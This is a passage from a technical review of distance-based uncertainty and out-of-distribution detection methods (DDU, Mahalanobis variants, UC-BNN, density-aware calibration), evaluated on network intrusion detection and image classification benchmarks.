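Even with perfect estimates, one Gaussian can be the wrong shape, because a good classifier's feature vectors usually form several clusters. Suppose two equally common classes have means of −5 and +5 on one feature, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to both classes has a mean of 0. A new input at 0 is five standard deviations from either class mean and resembles nothing in the training data, but its Mahalanobis distance is 0, so it is treated as more familiar than any training input. An attack that combined traits of several known kinds of traffic might fall between clusters like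 this, and UC-BNN would leave its predicted uncertainty unchanged.

### One Gaussian for each class

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, avoid the gap problem by fitting a separate Gaussian to each class. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), computes the density

$$q(z)=\sum_{c}\pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\,\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training inputs in class $c$, and $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the mean and covariance of that class's feature vectors. The score is $-\ln q(z)$, so a low density means high epistemic uncertainty. DDU uses a single ordinary network, whose softmax entropy serves as the aleatoric part. Fitting the Gaussians takes one pass through the training set.

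In the two-class example, the density is 0.20 at +5 and 0.0000015 at 0, which gives scores of 1.6 and 13.4. DDU therefore correctly ranks the input in the gap as less familiar.

The disadvantage is that each class needs enough data to estimate its own covariance matrix. With 64 features, the matrix has 2,080 distinct entries, and hundreds of thousands of flows per class are enough to estimate them. With 1,024 features, it has 524,800, but ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, has only about 1,300 per class. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that attempts to fit such mixtures to an already trained network at ImageNet scale have not succeeded so far.

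A common compromise, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps a separate mean for each class but shares one covariance matrix among them. The matrix describes how inputs spread around their own class mean, so it excludes the distance between classes. The score is the smallest Mahalanobis distance from the input to any class mean.

### Distance to the nearest training point

Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, make no assumption about the shape of the data. Their method, Distance-Aware Prior (DAP) calibration, widens the prior over the weights as distance grows. If $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector of input $x$, the distance is

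$$d_0(x)=\min_{i}\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\big\|_2$$

where $x_i$ runs over the training inputs. It is zero for every training input, which DAP calibration needs in order to leave the original posterior intact.

The distance to the nearest training point can follow clusters of any shape, but it is Euclidean, so a feature with a large spread can dominate the rest. One stray training point also makes everything around it count as close to the training data. Using the distance to the fifth or tenth nearest point reduces that problem. Either distance requires storing and searching the training set's feature vectors, which can take a lot of memory and computation.

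The table compares the measures on the two-class example. The last column gives typical values for 1,000 training points in each class.

| Position of input | One Gaussian | Nearest class mean, shared covariance | DDU score | Nearest training point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5, centre of a class | 0.98 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.001 |
| +7, edge of a class | 1.37 | 2 | 3.6 | 0.01 |
| 0, in the gap | 0 | 5 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
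| +10, outside both | 1.96 | 5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |

Every measure except the single Gaussian ranks both unfamiliar inputs above both familiar ones. The single Gaussian still ranks the outermost input highest, so it can work well when unfamiliar inputs lie outside the whole cloud of training data rather than between its clusters.

### Two later repairs

Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance in 2021 to detect inputs that differ only slightly from the known classes. As Müller and Hein describe it, the method fits both the class Gaussians with a shared covariance and one global Gaussian, then subtracts one squared distance from the other:

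$$\min_c d_c(z)^2 - d_{\text{global}}(z)^2$$

A feature that is uncorrelated with the rest and has the same distribution in every class contributes equally to both terms, so it cancels out. Image brightness might be such a feature. Without the subtraction, random variation in hundreds of these features could hide a small difference in a feature that matters.

However, the cancellation also removes large deviations. If an input is 30 standard deviations from the mean on such a feature, the feature adds 900 to both terms and nothing to the score. With $K$ classes, at most $K-1$ directions in feature space affect the difference between the two terms. For seven traffic classes and 64 features, an input could move any distance in at least 58 directions without changing its score, so the relative distance is a poor choice for uncertainty that should keep rising far from the data.

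Müller and Hein's own repair, Mahalanobis++, addresses a different weakness, which is that the Mahalanobis distance works well on some networks and badly on others that classify just as accurately. An image network called SwinV2-B labelled 87.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar photographs, the distance missed 58.2% of the unfamiliar ones in a test set called NINCO. On a vision transformer with a lower accuracy of 84.5%, it missed only 31.3%.

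They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. In a Gaussian with around a thousand dimensions, nearly all samples from one class should have almost the same length. In SwinV2-B the lengths varied widely within and between classes, and long vectors had high distances whether or not the image was familiar. Many unfamiliar images had short vectors, so they had low distances. This also explains why the method often fails on apparently easy cases such as plain black images, which produce weak activations.

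The repair is to divide every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance:

$$\tilde z = \frac{z}{\|z\|_2}$$

After this step, a measure of the mismatch between the class covariances and the shared covariance fell from 0.26 to 0.12 in SwinV2-B and stayed at 0.05 in the vision transformer. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks and found that detection consistently improved.

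Discarding the length has a drawback, though, when inputs have no maximum. Far out along a line, the feature vector of a ReLU network has the form $ta+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are fixed vectors, for the same reason that the logits are linear there. Dividing by the length makes it approach $a/\|a\|$ as $t$ grows, so the distance levels off at a value that may be high or low. Tests on photographs can't show which is more common in network traffic, because pixel values are bounded.

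### Feature collapse

Distance between feature vectors is only useful if different inputs have different feature vectors. Training a classifier does not ensure this, because it only optimizes the network to separate the known classes. Suppose packet size alone distinguishes the known kinds of traffic, and the network learns to ignore duration. A flow with a normal packet size that lasts a thousand times longer than any training flow will then have an ordinary feature vector. Mapping very different inputs to nearly the same feature vector is called feature collapse, and no measure of distance between feature vectors can correct it.

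The ReLU function can cause collapse directly, since it maps both −1 and −1,000 to zero. If every unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero along some direction, the feature vector stays constant however far the input moves that way.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained several networks on handwritten digits, including deliberately ambiguous ones, and tested them on images of clothing. The densities of digits and clothing overlapped in two older architectures, LeNet and VGG-16, but separated much better in a residual network with the remedies described below. On the harder task of distinguishing ImageNet photographs from a set chosen to be difficult, DDU had an AUROC of 0.52 with VGG-16 and 0.63 with a wide residual network. These architectures differ in several ways, so the remedies may not be the only cause of the improvement.

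The remedies aim at a two-sided bound on how much the network stretches distances:

$$K_L\,\|x_1-x_2\| \;\le\; \|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\| \;\le\; K_U\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

A function that satisfies this with a positive $K_L$ is bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound prevents collapse by keeping the feature vectors of distant inputs apart. The upper bound prevents tiny changes in the input from producing huge changes in the features.

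Spectral normalization enforces the upper bound. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the method rescales the matrix whenever this factor exceeds a chosen cap. Density-aware methods for other kinds of network use it for the same purpose. For example, *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) uses it to bound distances between features by distances between inputs. Spectral normalization alone does not prevent collapse, since a matrix of zeros satisfies any upper bound.

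The lower bound comes from combining spectral normalization with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that the layer computes $x+f(x)$ instead of $f(x)$. If $f$ stretches distances by at most a factor $L<1$, then

$$(1-L)\,\|x_1-x_2\| \;\le\; \big\|x_1+f(x_1)-x_2-f(x_2)\big\| \;\le\; (1+L)\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $L=0.5$, two inputs that are 10 apart are between 5 and 15 apart after one layer, and between 1.25 and 33.75 apart after three.

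In practice, engineers often give up the guarantee. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) sets the cap at 3 in its experiments with spectral normalization. With $L=3$, the lower bound above is negative and guarantees nothing. *probly* (2026), which summarises DDU among other methods, accordingly calls the resulting feature map only approximately bi-Lipschitz. Whatever the training method, a continuous function from 3,072 pixel values to a few hundred features must also map some different images to the same feature vector. This limit does not apply to Talpini and colleagues' flow records, which have fewer values than the 64 features.

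UC-BNN uses skip connections and two activation functions, LeakyReLU and ELU, that let some of a negative signal through. These make collapse less likely but do not rule it out. For example, if a layer learns $f(x)=-x$ over some region, the skip connection adds $x$ back and the output is zero for every input there.

Another remedy, used by an earlier method called DUQ, is to penalise the network during training when a small change in its input alters the features too much or too little. Mukhoti and colleagues prefer spectral normalization because it is faster and makes training more stable.

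### How post-hoc these methods are

An engineer must choose skip connections, spectral normalization and penalties before training, so methods that need them are only partly post-hoc. One can fit UC-BNN's Gaussian to an existing BNN in an afternoon, but if that BNN was built without skip connections, the result isn't the model that Talpini and colleagues tested. With the changed architecture, UC-BNN labelled 96.5% of known flows correctly, almost the same as their plain BNN.

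DAP calibration is easier to apply because it needs no change to the network or its training. But it takes its feature vectors from the same last hidden layer, so if those vectors have collapsed, its distances will be too small.

Müller and Hein used existing networks without modification, and their results suggest that ordinary training is often good enough. However, many of those networks were trained on very large and varied collections of images, and training an intrusion detector on seven classes does much less to encourage varied features.

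One can also look for the missing information in earlier layers, where less of it is likely to have been lost. *Probabilistic Skip Connections* reduces the number of features from an intermediate layer, then fits a Gaussian to each class. It does not require spectral normalization. Capelli and colleagues compress the values from each of several layers, group them into clusters, and check whether the pattern of clusters across layers is typical of the predicted class. This worked well on VGG-16, the architecture on which DDU had done poorly, although the two groups used different tests.

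### Whether distance answers the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to this whole approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that neither a distance nor a predictive distribution measures whether an input came from a different source than the training data. A distance measures whether the input's features are unusual, and a predictive distribution measures whether the network is unsure which known label to give. A network that has only had to separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks can give a dog features very like a cat's.

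They trained such a network, a ResNet-18, and used dogs as the unfamiliar class. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A ResNet-18 has skip connections, so skip connections alone did not solve the problem.

To test whether a better distance would help, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the feature vectors of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector could not be trained this way, because it would not have examples of the unfamiliar data in advance. The classifier still made errors, which they call irreducible. For ImageNet and a similar set of unfamiliar photographs, the error (1 minus the AUROC) stayed above 5% even for the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale image data.

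In a second experiment, on features that are present but irrelevant, Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose which directions in feature space to keep. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on other sets. Nobody can choose the right directions for a new attack, because its appearance isn't known in advance. The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to discount irrelevant features using familiar data alone, but Li and colleagues find that it doesn't remove the problem.

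They also criticise combining distance with uncertainty, as UC-BNN does. When they added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a score based on the network's highest probability, the sum helped some networks on images of textures but had no clear advantage on two other datasets. If the network gives a dog the features of a cat, both scores are wrong because both depend on those features.

One good answer from defenders of distance is that the word "irreducible" is too strong. In the two-class example above, a linear classifier cannot separate unfamiliar inputs at 0 from familiar ones at −5 and +5, so its AUROC would be 0.5, while DDU would separate them almost perfectly. A linear classifier is more capable with hundreds of features, but its error is still not a lower bound for every distance-based method.

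One of Li and colleagues' own arguments also supports using distance. Like Henning and colleagues, they point out that enough training data can remove a BNN's epistemic uncertainty even about unfamiliar inputs. In their test, a last-layer Laplace approximation got worse at detecting such inputs with more data, until it approached the level of an ordinary network. But if the training data never come within 3 units of some point in feature space, the nearest training point stays at least 3 units away however many examples one collects. A distance term therefore has the most to add when a BNN has a large training set.

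Distance-based recalibration arguably aims only to lower confidence where there are no data to support it, not to identify where an input came from, and a distant input deserves less confidence whatever its source. This is a fair defence of using distance to correct confidence, but a weaker defence of using it as an alarm, because an operator who wants to catch ransomware does care where the input came from. Distance can also flag harmless changes, such as normal traffic from a new device.

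None of these approaches handles the dog that has a cat's features. Li and colleagues suggest that an extra class for "anything else" would be the natural solution, but they find that it works only when its training examples resemble the later unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice. They acknowledge that training on many varied classes first generally helps, which fits the idea that further improvement would come from richer features rather than a better distance measure.

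### Whether the Bayesian part still helps

If most of the benefit comes from measuring distance, an ordinary network with a good distance measure might be enough. Raina and Schmah's comparison of Bayesian and non-Bayesian scores offers some evidence. They measured distance between logits rather than feature vectors. For the Bayesian version, they averaged the logits of 500 sampled networks before computing the distance.

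The table gives AUROCs averaged over four unfamiliar datasets, with 1,000 training images for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. The adjusted distance in the last row also accounts for how close the input is to each class separately, so it is larger for inputs that are almost equally close to several classes.

| Score | MNIST, one network | MNIST, BNN | CIFAR-10, one network | CIFAR-10, BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
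| Entropy | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.905 | 0.912 |
| Largest logit | 0.504 | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.926 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.854 | 0.865 | 0.818 | 0.813 |
| Adjusted distance | 0.870 | 0.938 | 0.903 | 0.909 |

On MNIST, the BNN improved entropy by 18 percentage points, the adjusted distance by nearly 7, and plain distance by only 1. On CIFAR-10, the adjusted distance improved by less than 1 point and plain distance got slightly worse. Differences of a point or less over four datasets are too small to mean much.

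The large gains in detection on MNIST may also be less due to uncertainty than they seem. The BNN classified 95.2% of the digits correctly, against 88.3% for the ordinary network, so it had probably learned better logits overall. On CIFAR-10, where both networks began from weights trained on ImageNet, the accuracy gap was smaller (88.0% against 86.1%), and so were the gains in detection.

These results suggest that averaging over the posterior adds little to a plain distance. They leave open whether a BNN's epistemic uncertainty would be useful alongside a distance, because none of the scores adds the two together. Talpini and colleagues came closer to testing this. On the three held-out attacks, UC-BNN had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.81 for DDU, even though UC-BNN describes the data more crudely, with a single Gaussian. The most likely reason is the BNN's own uncertainty, although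 the two networks also differed in their activation functions and training. Below 20% FPR, UC-BNN scored 0.69 and DDU scored 0.65, a difference of less than two standard errors.

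## Adding a distance term to the predicted uncertainty

UC-BNN combines the disagreement between a BNN's sampled networks with the distance of an input's feature vector from the training data. Talpini and colleagues wanted to keep the BNN's behaviour on familiar traffic, so the distance has no effect until a flow is farther from the training data than almost all known flows. Beyond that point, greater distance adds more to the predicted uncertainty.

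### How UC-BNN works

The method has five steps:

1. Train a BNN by variational inference. It has two hidden layers of 64 units, as the plain BNN does, but each layer has a skip connection, and LeakyReLU and ELU replace ReLU. A skip connection can only add a layer's input to its output if both have the same length, so an extra linear layer comes first.
2. Fit one Gaussian to the feature vectors of the training flows.
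3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance from the Gaussian's mean for known flows in a separate validation set. The 99.5th percentile of these distances becomes the cut-off $D$.
4. For a new flow, run the network ten times with freshly sampled weights. Compute the total and epistemic uncertainty from the ten predictions, and the distance $d$ from the feature vector.
5. If $d$ is greater than $D$, add a correction to both the total and the epistemic uncertainty.

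The correction is

$$\delta(d)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } d\le D\\[4pt] 2H_{\max}\Big(\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\tfrac{d}{D}-1\big)-\tfrac12\Big) & \text{if } d>D\end{cases}$$

where $H_{\max}=\ln K$ is the maximum entropy for $K$ known classes. At $d=D$ the sigmoid is 1/2, so the correction starts from zero without a jump. As $d$ grows, the sigmoid approaches 1 and the correction approaches $H_{\max}$.

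The corrected total uncertainty can exceed $H_{\max}$, the maximum possible entropy for $K$ classes. When it does, UC-BNN adds only $H_{\max}-T$ to both quantities, where $T$ is the original total uncertainty.

With seven known classes, $H_{\max}$ is 1.946 nats. Suppose the BNN gives a flow a probability of 0.986 of being benign and divides the rest evenly among the six attacks. The total uncertainty is then about 0.10 nats. If 0.06 of this is aleatoric and 0.04 epistemic, the correction has the following effect:

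| Distance | Correction | Total after correction | Epistemic after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ or less | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| $1.1D$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| $1.5D$ | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| $2D$ | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| $3D$ | 1.48 | 1.58 | 1.52 |
| $5D$ | 1.88, reduced to 1.85 by the cap | 1.946 | 1.89 |

This flow reaches the cap at $4.6D$. A flow with original total $T$ reaches it at a distance of $D\,\big(1+\ln\frac{2H_{\max}-T}{T}\big)$, so a flow with an original total of 1.00 nats reaches it at $2.1D$.

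### Consequences of the design

The correction depends on the ratio of $d$ to $D$, so it grows slowly just outside the data. If the 64 features were exactly Gaussian, $D$ would be about 9.8. Fewer than one familiar flow in 10,000 would then lie beyond $1.1D$, yet the correction there would be only 0.10 nats. A flow would have to be nearly 20 from the mean to gain 0.90 nats. Real features are unlikely to be exactly Gaussian, so these numbers are only a guide. Talpini and colleagues treat the percentile as an adjustable setting but report no results for other values.

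A slow start matters most for a detector that uses total uncertainty. A familiar flow that is equally likely to be either of two kinds has a total uncertainty of 0.69 nats. The unfamiliar flow in the table has only 0.58 nats at $1.5D$, so the detector would rank it as more familiar. A detector that uses epistemic uncertainty avoids this problem if the sampled networks agree that the familiar flow is ambiguous.

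All flows that reach the cap have the same total uncertainty, 1.946 nats, so a detector can no longer rank them by that score. Their epistemic uncertainty becomes $H_{\max}$ minus the aleatoric part, so it still varies from flow to flow but no longer depends on distance.

This gives an odd result for a distant flow when every sampled network outputs nearly equal probabilities. Suppose the flow's total uncertainty is 1.90 nats, of which 1.86 is aleatoric. The gap is only 0.046, so its epistemic uncertainty rises from 0.04 to 0.09 and stays there at any greater distance. A detector that uses epistemic uncertainty would rank this flow below the confidently labelled flow at $1.1D$. This should be rare at very large distances, where each sampled network tends to be confident in some class, but it could happen at shorter distances. Talpini and colleagues do not say whether their detection results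 use total or epistemic uncertainty.

UC-BNN doesn't change the class probabilities, so the ECE also stays the same. A flow at $5D$ can have the maximum possible entropy and still be assigned a 0.986 probability of being benign. An operator who looks at the corrected uncertainty will notice the problem, but the correction has no effect on software that reads only the probabilities.

One could make the two outputs consistent by mixing the predicted probabilities with a uniform distribution until their entropy matched the corrected total. At $2D$, where the total is 1.00, this would lower the probability of "benign" from 0.986 to about 0.75. UC-BNN does not include this step.

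The aleatoric part is also unchanged, because the total and the epistemic part rise by the same amount. This is sensible, since a large distance indicates missing data rather than noise.

The reason for adding the distance term, rather than multiplying by it or taking the larger of the two, is weaker. Talpini and colleagues note that entropy is additive, but that rule applies to the joint entropy of independent random variables, and the distance term isn't an entropy. They also describe the correction as a heuristic way to place a prior on the expected uncertainty, which seems fairer, because the formula has the desired shape but does not follow from Bayes' theorem.

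Talpini and colleagues did not specify in their 2023 preprint which sampled network should supply the feature vector. In the journal version, published in September 2024, they explain that they average the feature vectors over the ten runs. It is less clear whether they did the same for the training flows before fitting the Gaussian. If they used single runs there, random variation between runs would make the Gaussian too wide and the distances of new flows too small. Averaging the feature vectors of the validation flows in the same way as those of new flows would offset part of this error, because $D$ would shrink as well.

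The correction assumes that the training flows are a fair sample of known traffic. This assumption fails at the start of active learning, when the network has been trained on only a small batch of labelled flows. For that task, Talpini and colleagues switch the correction off and select flows by the BNN's original epistemic uncertainty.

### Results on network traffic

Talpini and colleagues withheld some of the attacks in the NF-ToN-IoT-v2 dataset from training, then measured how well each method separated them from known traffic. In the first test they withheld the three rarest attacks: backdoors, man-in-the-middle attacks and ransomware. In the second they also withheld password attacks, denial of service and injection. In the third they also withheld cross-site scripting and distributed denial of service, which left only benign traffic and scanning as known classes. The test sets contained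 equal numbers of flows from each withheld attack, so the common ones did not dominate the results.

They compared UC-BNN and the plain BNN with five other methods. Two of them, the plain network and DDU, appeared in earlier sections. The third is an energy score, normally $-\ln\sum_k e^{f_k}$, where $f_k$ are the logits of an ordinary network. Inputs with high scores are treated as unfamiliar. The fourth is a random forest of 25 decision trees, each trained on a different random resample of the data. Disagreement between the trees gives an epistemic uncertainty by the same formula as for a BNN. The fifth is the Energy-based Flow Classifier (EFC), which Souza and colleagues developed for intrusion detection. It fits a statistical model to each known class and flags flows that fit none of the models well.

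The table gives the AUROC and the rescaled area below 20% FPR. The rescaled area is the average TPR over that range, so 0.69 means the detector catches 69% of the withheld flows on average.

| Method | Below 20% FPR: 3 withheld | 6 withheld | 8 withheld | AUROC: 3 withheld | 6 withheld | 8 withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Energy score | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
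| DDU | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| BNN | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| UC-BNN | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| EFC | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

UC-BNN does better than the BNN in all six comparisons, though not always by a convincing margin. With three attacks withheld, the differences in AUROC and below 20% FPR are both about three standard errors. With six, the difference below 20% FPR is about 2.5 standard errors, but the difference in AUROC is less than one. With eight, neither is much more than one. By contrast, the improvement over DDU below 20% FPR is small with three attacks withheld and grows to 0.18, about eight standard errors, with eight withheld.

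The random forest is the strongest competitor. Below 20% FPR, it beats UC-BNN in two of the three tests, and it labels 98.3% of known flows correctly, compared with 96.5% for UC-BNN. But its overall AUROC is lower than UC-BNN's in every test.

With eight attacks withheld, the forest's average TPR is 0.78 below 20% FPR and 0.80 overall. Its average above 20% FPR must therefore also be about 0.80, which means it catches nearly four-fifths of the withheld flows at a low FPR and almost none of the rest until the FPR is very high. The same calculation gives UC-BNN an average TPR of 0.99 above 20% FPR, so it is a better choice for the few operators who can tolerate many false positives. Talpini and colleagues report that UC-BNN had the highest TPR of all methods between about 7% and 40% FPR, so another method did better below that range.

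They put more weight on consistency. Below 20% FPR, UC-BNN stays between 0.69 and 0.74, while the random forest drops to 0.63 in the middle test and EFC falls to 0.23 in the last one. This consistency is an advantage because nobody knows in advance which attacks will be new. However, three tests are a weak basis for ranking methods by robustness, especially when they overlap. Each test withholds all the attacks withheld in the one before and adds more, and the tests always withhold the rarer attacks.

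The journal version leaves these figures unchanged and adds a second dataset, CIC-IDS2017, with about 80 features for each flow. After dropping three attacks with very few examples, Talpini and colleagues had benign traffic and 11 attacks. They withheld four, seven and then nine of the attacks, and report the averages over these three tests:

| Method | Below 20% FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.15 | 0.68 |
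| Energy score | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| DDU | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| BNN | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| UC-BNN | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Random forest | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| EFC | 0.36 | 0.69 |

UC-BNN again improves on the BNN, by 0.09 below 20% FPR and by 0.03 overall, but all the methods do badly. Averaged over FPRs up to 20%, UC-BNN misses about six in ten withheld flows. It still labels 98.9% of known flows correctly, more than on the first dataset, so its accuracy on known traffic doesn't show this weakness.

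On the first dataset, the BNN's own uncertainty seemed to help a good deal. On the second, UC-BNN also has exactly the same averages as DDU, which beats the plain BNN without using a distribution over weights. UC-BNN and DDU may detect different attacks despite having the same averages, but we can't tell from the published averages alone.

### Did the distance term cause the improvement?

UC-BNN differs from the BNN in its architecture as well as in the distance term, so the comparison above tests both changes together. Neither the preprint nor the journal version includes a test of the new architecture without the distance term. Such a test would need no extra training, because UC-BNN already computes the uncertainty of every flow before adding $\delta$, and the AUROC could be calculated from those values.

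Some evidence suggests that the architecture has an effect of its own. In Talpini and colleagues' active learning experiments, where the correction is off, UC-BNN performed differently from the BNN in the early rounds and, on the first dataset, levelled off at a slightly lower score. Active learning is a different task from detecting unknown attacks, so these results don't show whether the new architecture made detection better or worse, but they do suggest that one should not assume it had no effect.

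The distance term can raise the rank of a withheld flow only if that flow lies beyond $D$. With three attacks withheld, the AUROC rose by 0.07. If the distance term caused all of this rise, at least 7% of the withheld flows must lie beyond $D$. That minimum assumes the BNN had ranked every one of those flows below all known traffic. If it had ranked them no worse than the other withheld flows, which known flows outranked 16% of the time, the share would have to be at least 44%. Talpini and colleagues do not report this share. If it is low, much of the gain came from the architecture.

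Two other comparisons would be useful. The first is a plain BNN with the correction but not the new architecture, which is what most people with an existing BNN would want to use. The second is the Mahalanobis distance alone, measured on UC-BNN's own features. If the distance alone detected attacks as well as the sum does, there would be no reason to add the BNN's uncertainty. The comparison with DDU is only a rough substitute for this test because DDU uses a different network and a Gaussian for each class.

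I still expect the distance term to account for a good part of the gain, since DDU also relies on distance and beats the plain BNN on the second dataset. But I am inferring this from a different method.

### The reported calibration errors

Talpini and colleagues also report calibration errors, but the values cannot be right as they stand. On the first dataset, the ECE is 0.810 for the BNN and 0.809 for UC-BNN, both very high for a measure that cannot exceed 1. In the preprint, they call all the models well calibrated because their errors are below 1, but almost any model would meet that criterion.

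An ECE of 0.81 is also hard to reconcile with the BNN's accuracy of 96.5%. When only 3.5% of labels are wrong, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.035 to the ECE, so nearly all of the ECE would have to come from underconfidence. The BNN would then give its predicted labels an average probability of at most about 0.22, and the minimum with seven classes is 0.14. It would be very uncertain about almost all known traffic, and the correction could add little more uncertainty.

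The journal version drops the claim of good calibration and says only that most of the models perform similarly. It keeps the calibration figures and adds new ones for CIC-IDS2017. In the new figures, the ECE is higher than the maximum calibration error for all six models with calibration figures (0.860 against 0.835 for the BNN). The ECE is an average of the gaps across bins, so it cannot exceed the maximum calibration error, which is the largest of those gaps. There is probably a mistake in the code or the table.

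This means there is no reliable evidence on whether UC-BNN's class probabilities are well calibrated, and the correction would not improve them in any case. It doesn't directly cast doubt on the detection results, because those depend only on how the methods rank the flows.

### Making the temperature depend on distance

To correct the probabilities themselves, one can keep temperature scaling but use a higher temperature for inputs that lie farther away. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, call their version of this density-aware calibration (DAC). If $f(x)$ is the list of logits for input $x$, the new probabilities are

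$$p(y\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{f(x)}{S(x)}\right),\qquad S(x)=w_0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}w_l\,s_l(x)$$

Here $s_l(x)$ is the distance from the input to its $k$-th nearest training point, measured using the values in layer $l$. Each layer has its own weight $w_l$, and $w_0$ is a constant. Tomani and colleagues do not allow negative layer weights, because they would make the network more confident about outliers. As with ordinary temperature scaling, the predicted label stays the same.

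Suppose DAC uses one layer, with $w_0=0.7$ and $w_1=1$. An input at distance 0.3 has a temperature of 1, so its probabilities do not change. At distance 1.3 the temperature is 2. If the network gave "benign" a probability of 0.986 among seven classes, with the rest divided evenly, DAC lowers it to 0.77 and raises the entropy from 0.10 to 0.94 nats. The entropy is always consistent with the probabilities, unlike in UC-BNN.

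UC-BNN sets the strength of its correction by a fixed formula, whereas DAC learns it by minimising the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true labels on a validation set. This set comes from the same source as the training data, so DAC never trains on an unfamiliar input. It can only learn that the slightly unusual inputs in the validation set are misclassified more often, and extend that relationship to more distant inputs. If the validation set showed no such relationship, the weights would be close to zero and distant inputs would get no correction.

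In practice the relationship seems to carry over fairly well. Tomani and colleagues tested ordinary image classifiers on photographs with 18 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. The table gives the ECE as a percentage, averaged over clean and corrupted images. Like temperature scaling, spline calibration is a standard method that uses only the network's output, but it is more flexible.

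| Dataset and network | No calibration | Temperature scaling | With DAC | Spline calibration | With DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 34.4 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 23.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet169 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| ImageNet, BiT-M | 11.7 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
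| ImageNet, ViT-B | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

Adding DAC to five standard methods on twelve networks lowered the average ECE in 59 of 60 cases. In the other case, on CIFAR-100, it rose from 11.0% to 15.0%. The reductions ranged from almost nothing to nearly half of the error left by the standard method. On clean images, adding DAC to temperature scaling changed the ECE by less than half a percentage point for each of the six networks with detailed results.

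In the last row of the table, standard calibration did more harm than good. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports more widely that calibration methods that help on clean or mildly corrupted images leave networks worse than uncalibrated ones under severe corruption. For ViT-B, adding DAC to temperature scaling undid the damage but brought no further improvement.

The gains in detecting unfamiliar inputs were much smaller. Tomani and colleagues used DenseNet169 to distinguish ImageNet photographs from photographs of objects outside its 1,000 classes, with the highest class probability as the score. DAC raised the AUROC from 0.849 to 0.855 with temperature scaling, and from 0.837 to 0.855 with splines. Their table also gives an FPR of 4.87% at a TPR of 95% for one combination, but this must be a misprint, since it would imply an AUROC of at least 0.90 and the table gives 0.858. DAC therefore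 mainly improves probabilities on degraded but recognisable inputs, which is not the aim of UC-BNN.

DAC's use of several layers is probably one reason for its success. In the fitted weights, a few hidden layers mattered most, and the logits were never among them. Using every layer did not necessarily help, so Tomani and colleagues took one layer from each block of the network. They attribute the lack of improvement to overfitting, and acknowledge that choosing layers is difficult in very deep networks. The choice of $k$ mattered less, because DAC improved on the standard methods for every value they tried between 1 and 200.

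*Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks (2024)* criticises DAC for ignoring the labels of the nearby training points. If one input's ten nearest neighbours are all benign, and another's are five benign flows and five attacks at the same distance, DAC gives both inputs the same temperature, although the first deserves more confidence.

Other researchers have kept the idea but changed the measure of distance. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applies the idea to networks that locate objects in three dimensions. It uses a normalizing flow, a network that learns a probability density, to score how familiar each detected object's feature vector is. This score adjusts the temperature for the object's class and the predicted variances of the regression outputs. The score can adjust other standard calibration methods in the same way.

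*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that the newer method EBS gave its best results on corrupted images when combined with DAC. It also cautions that such methods need more testing on real changes in the data rather than artificial corruption.

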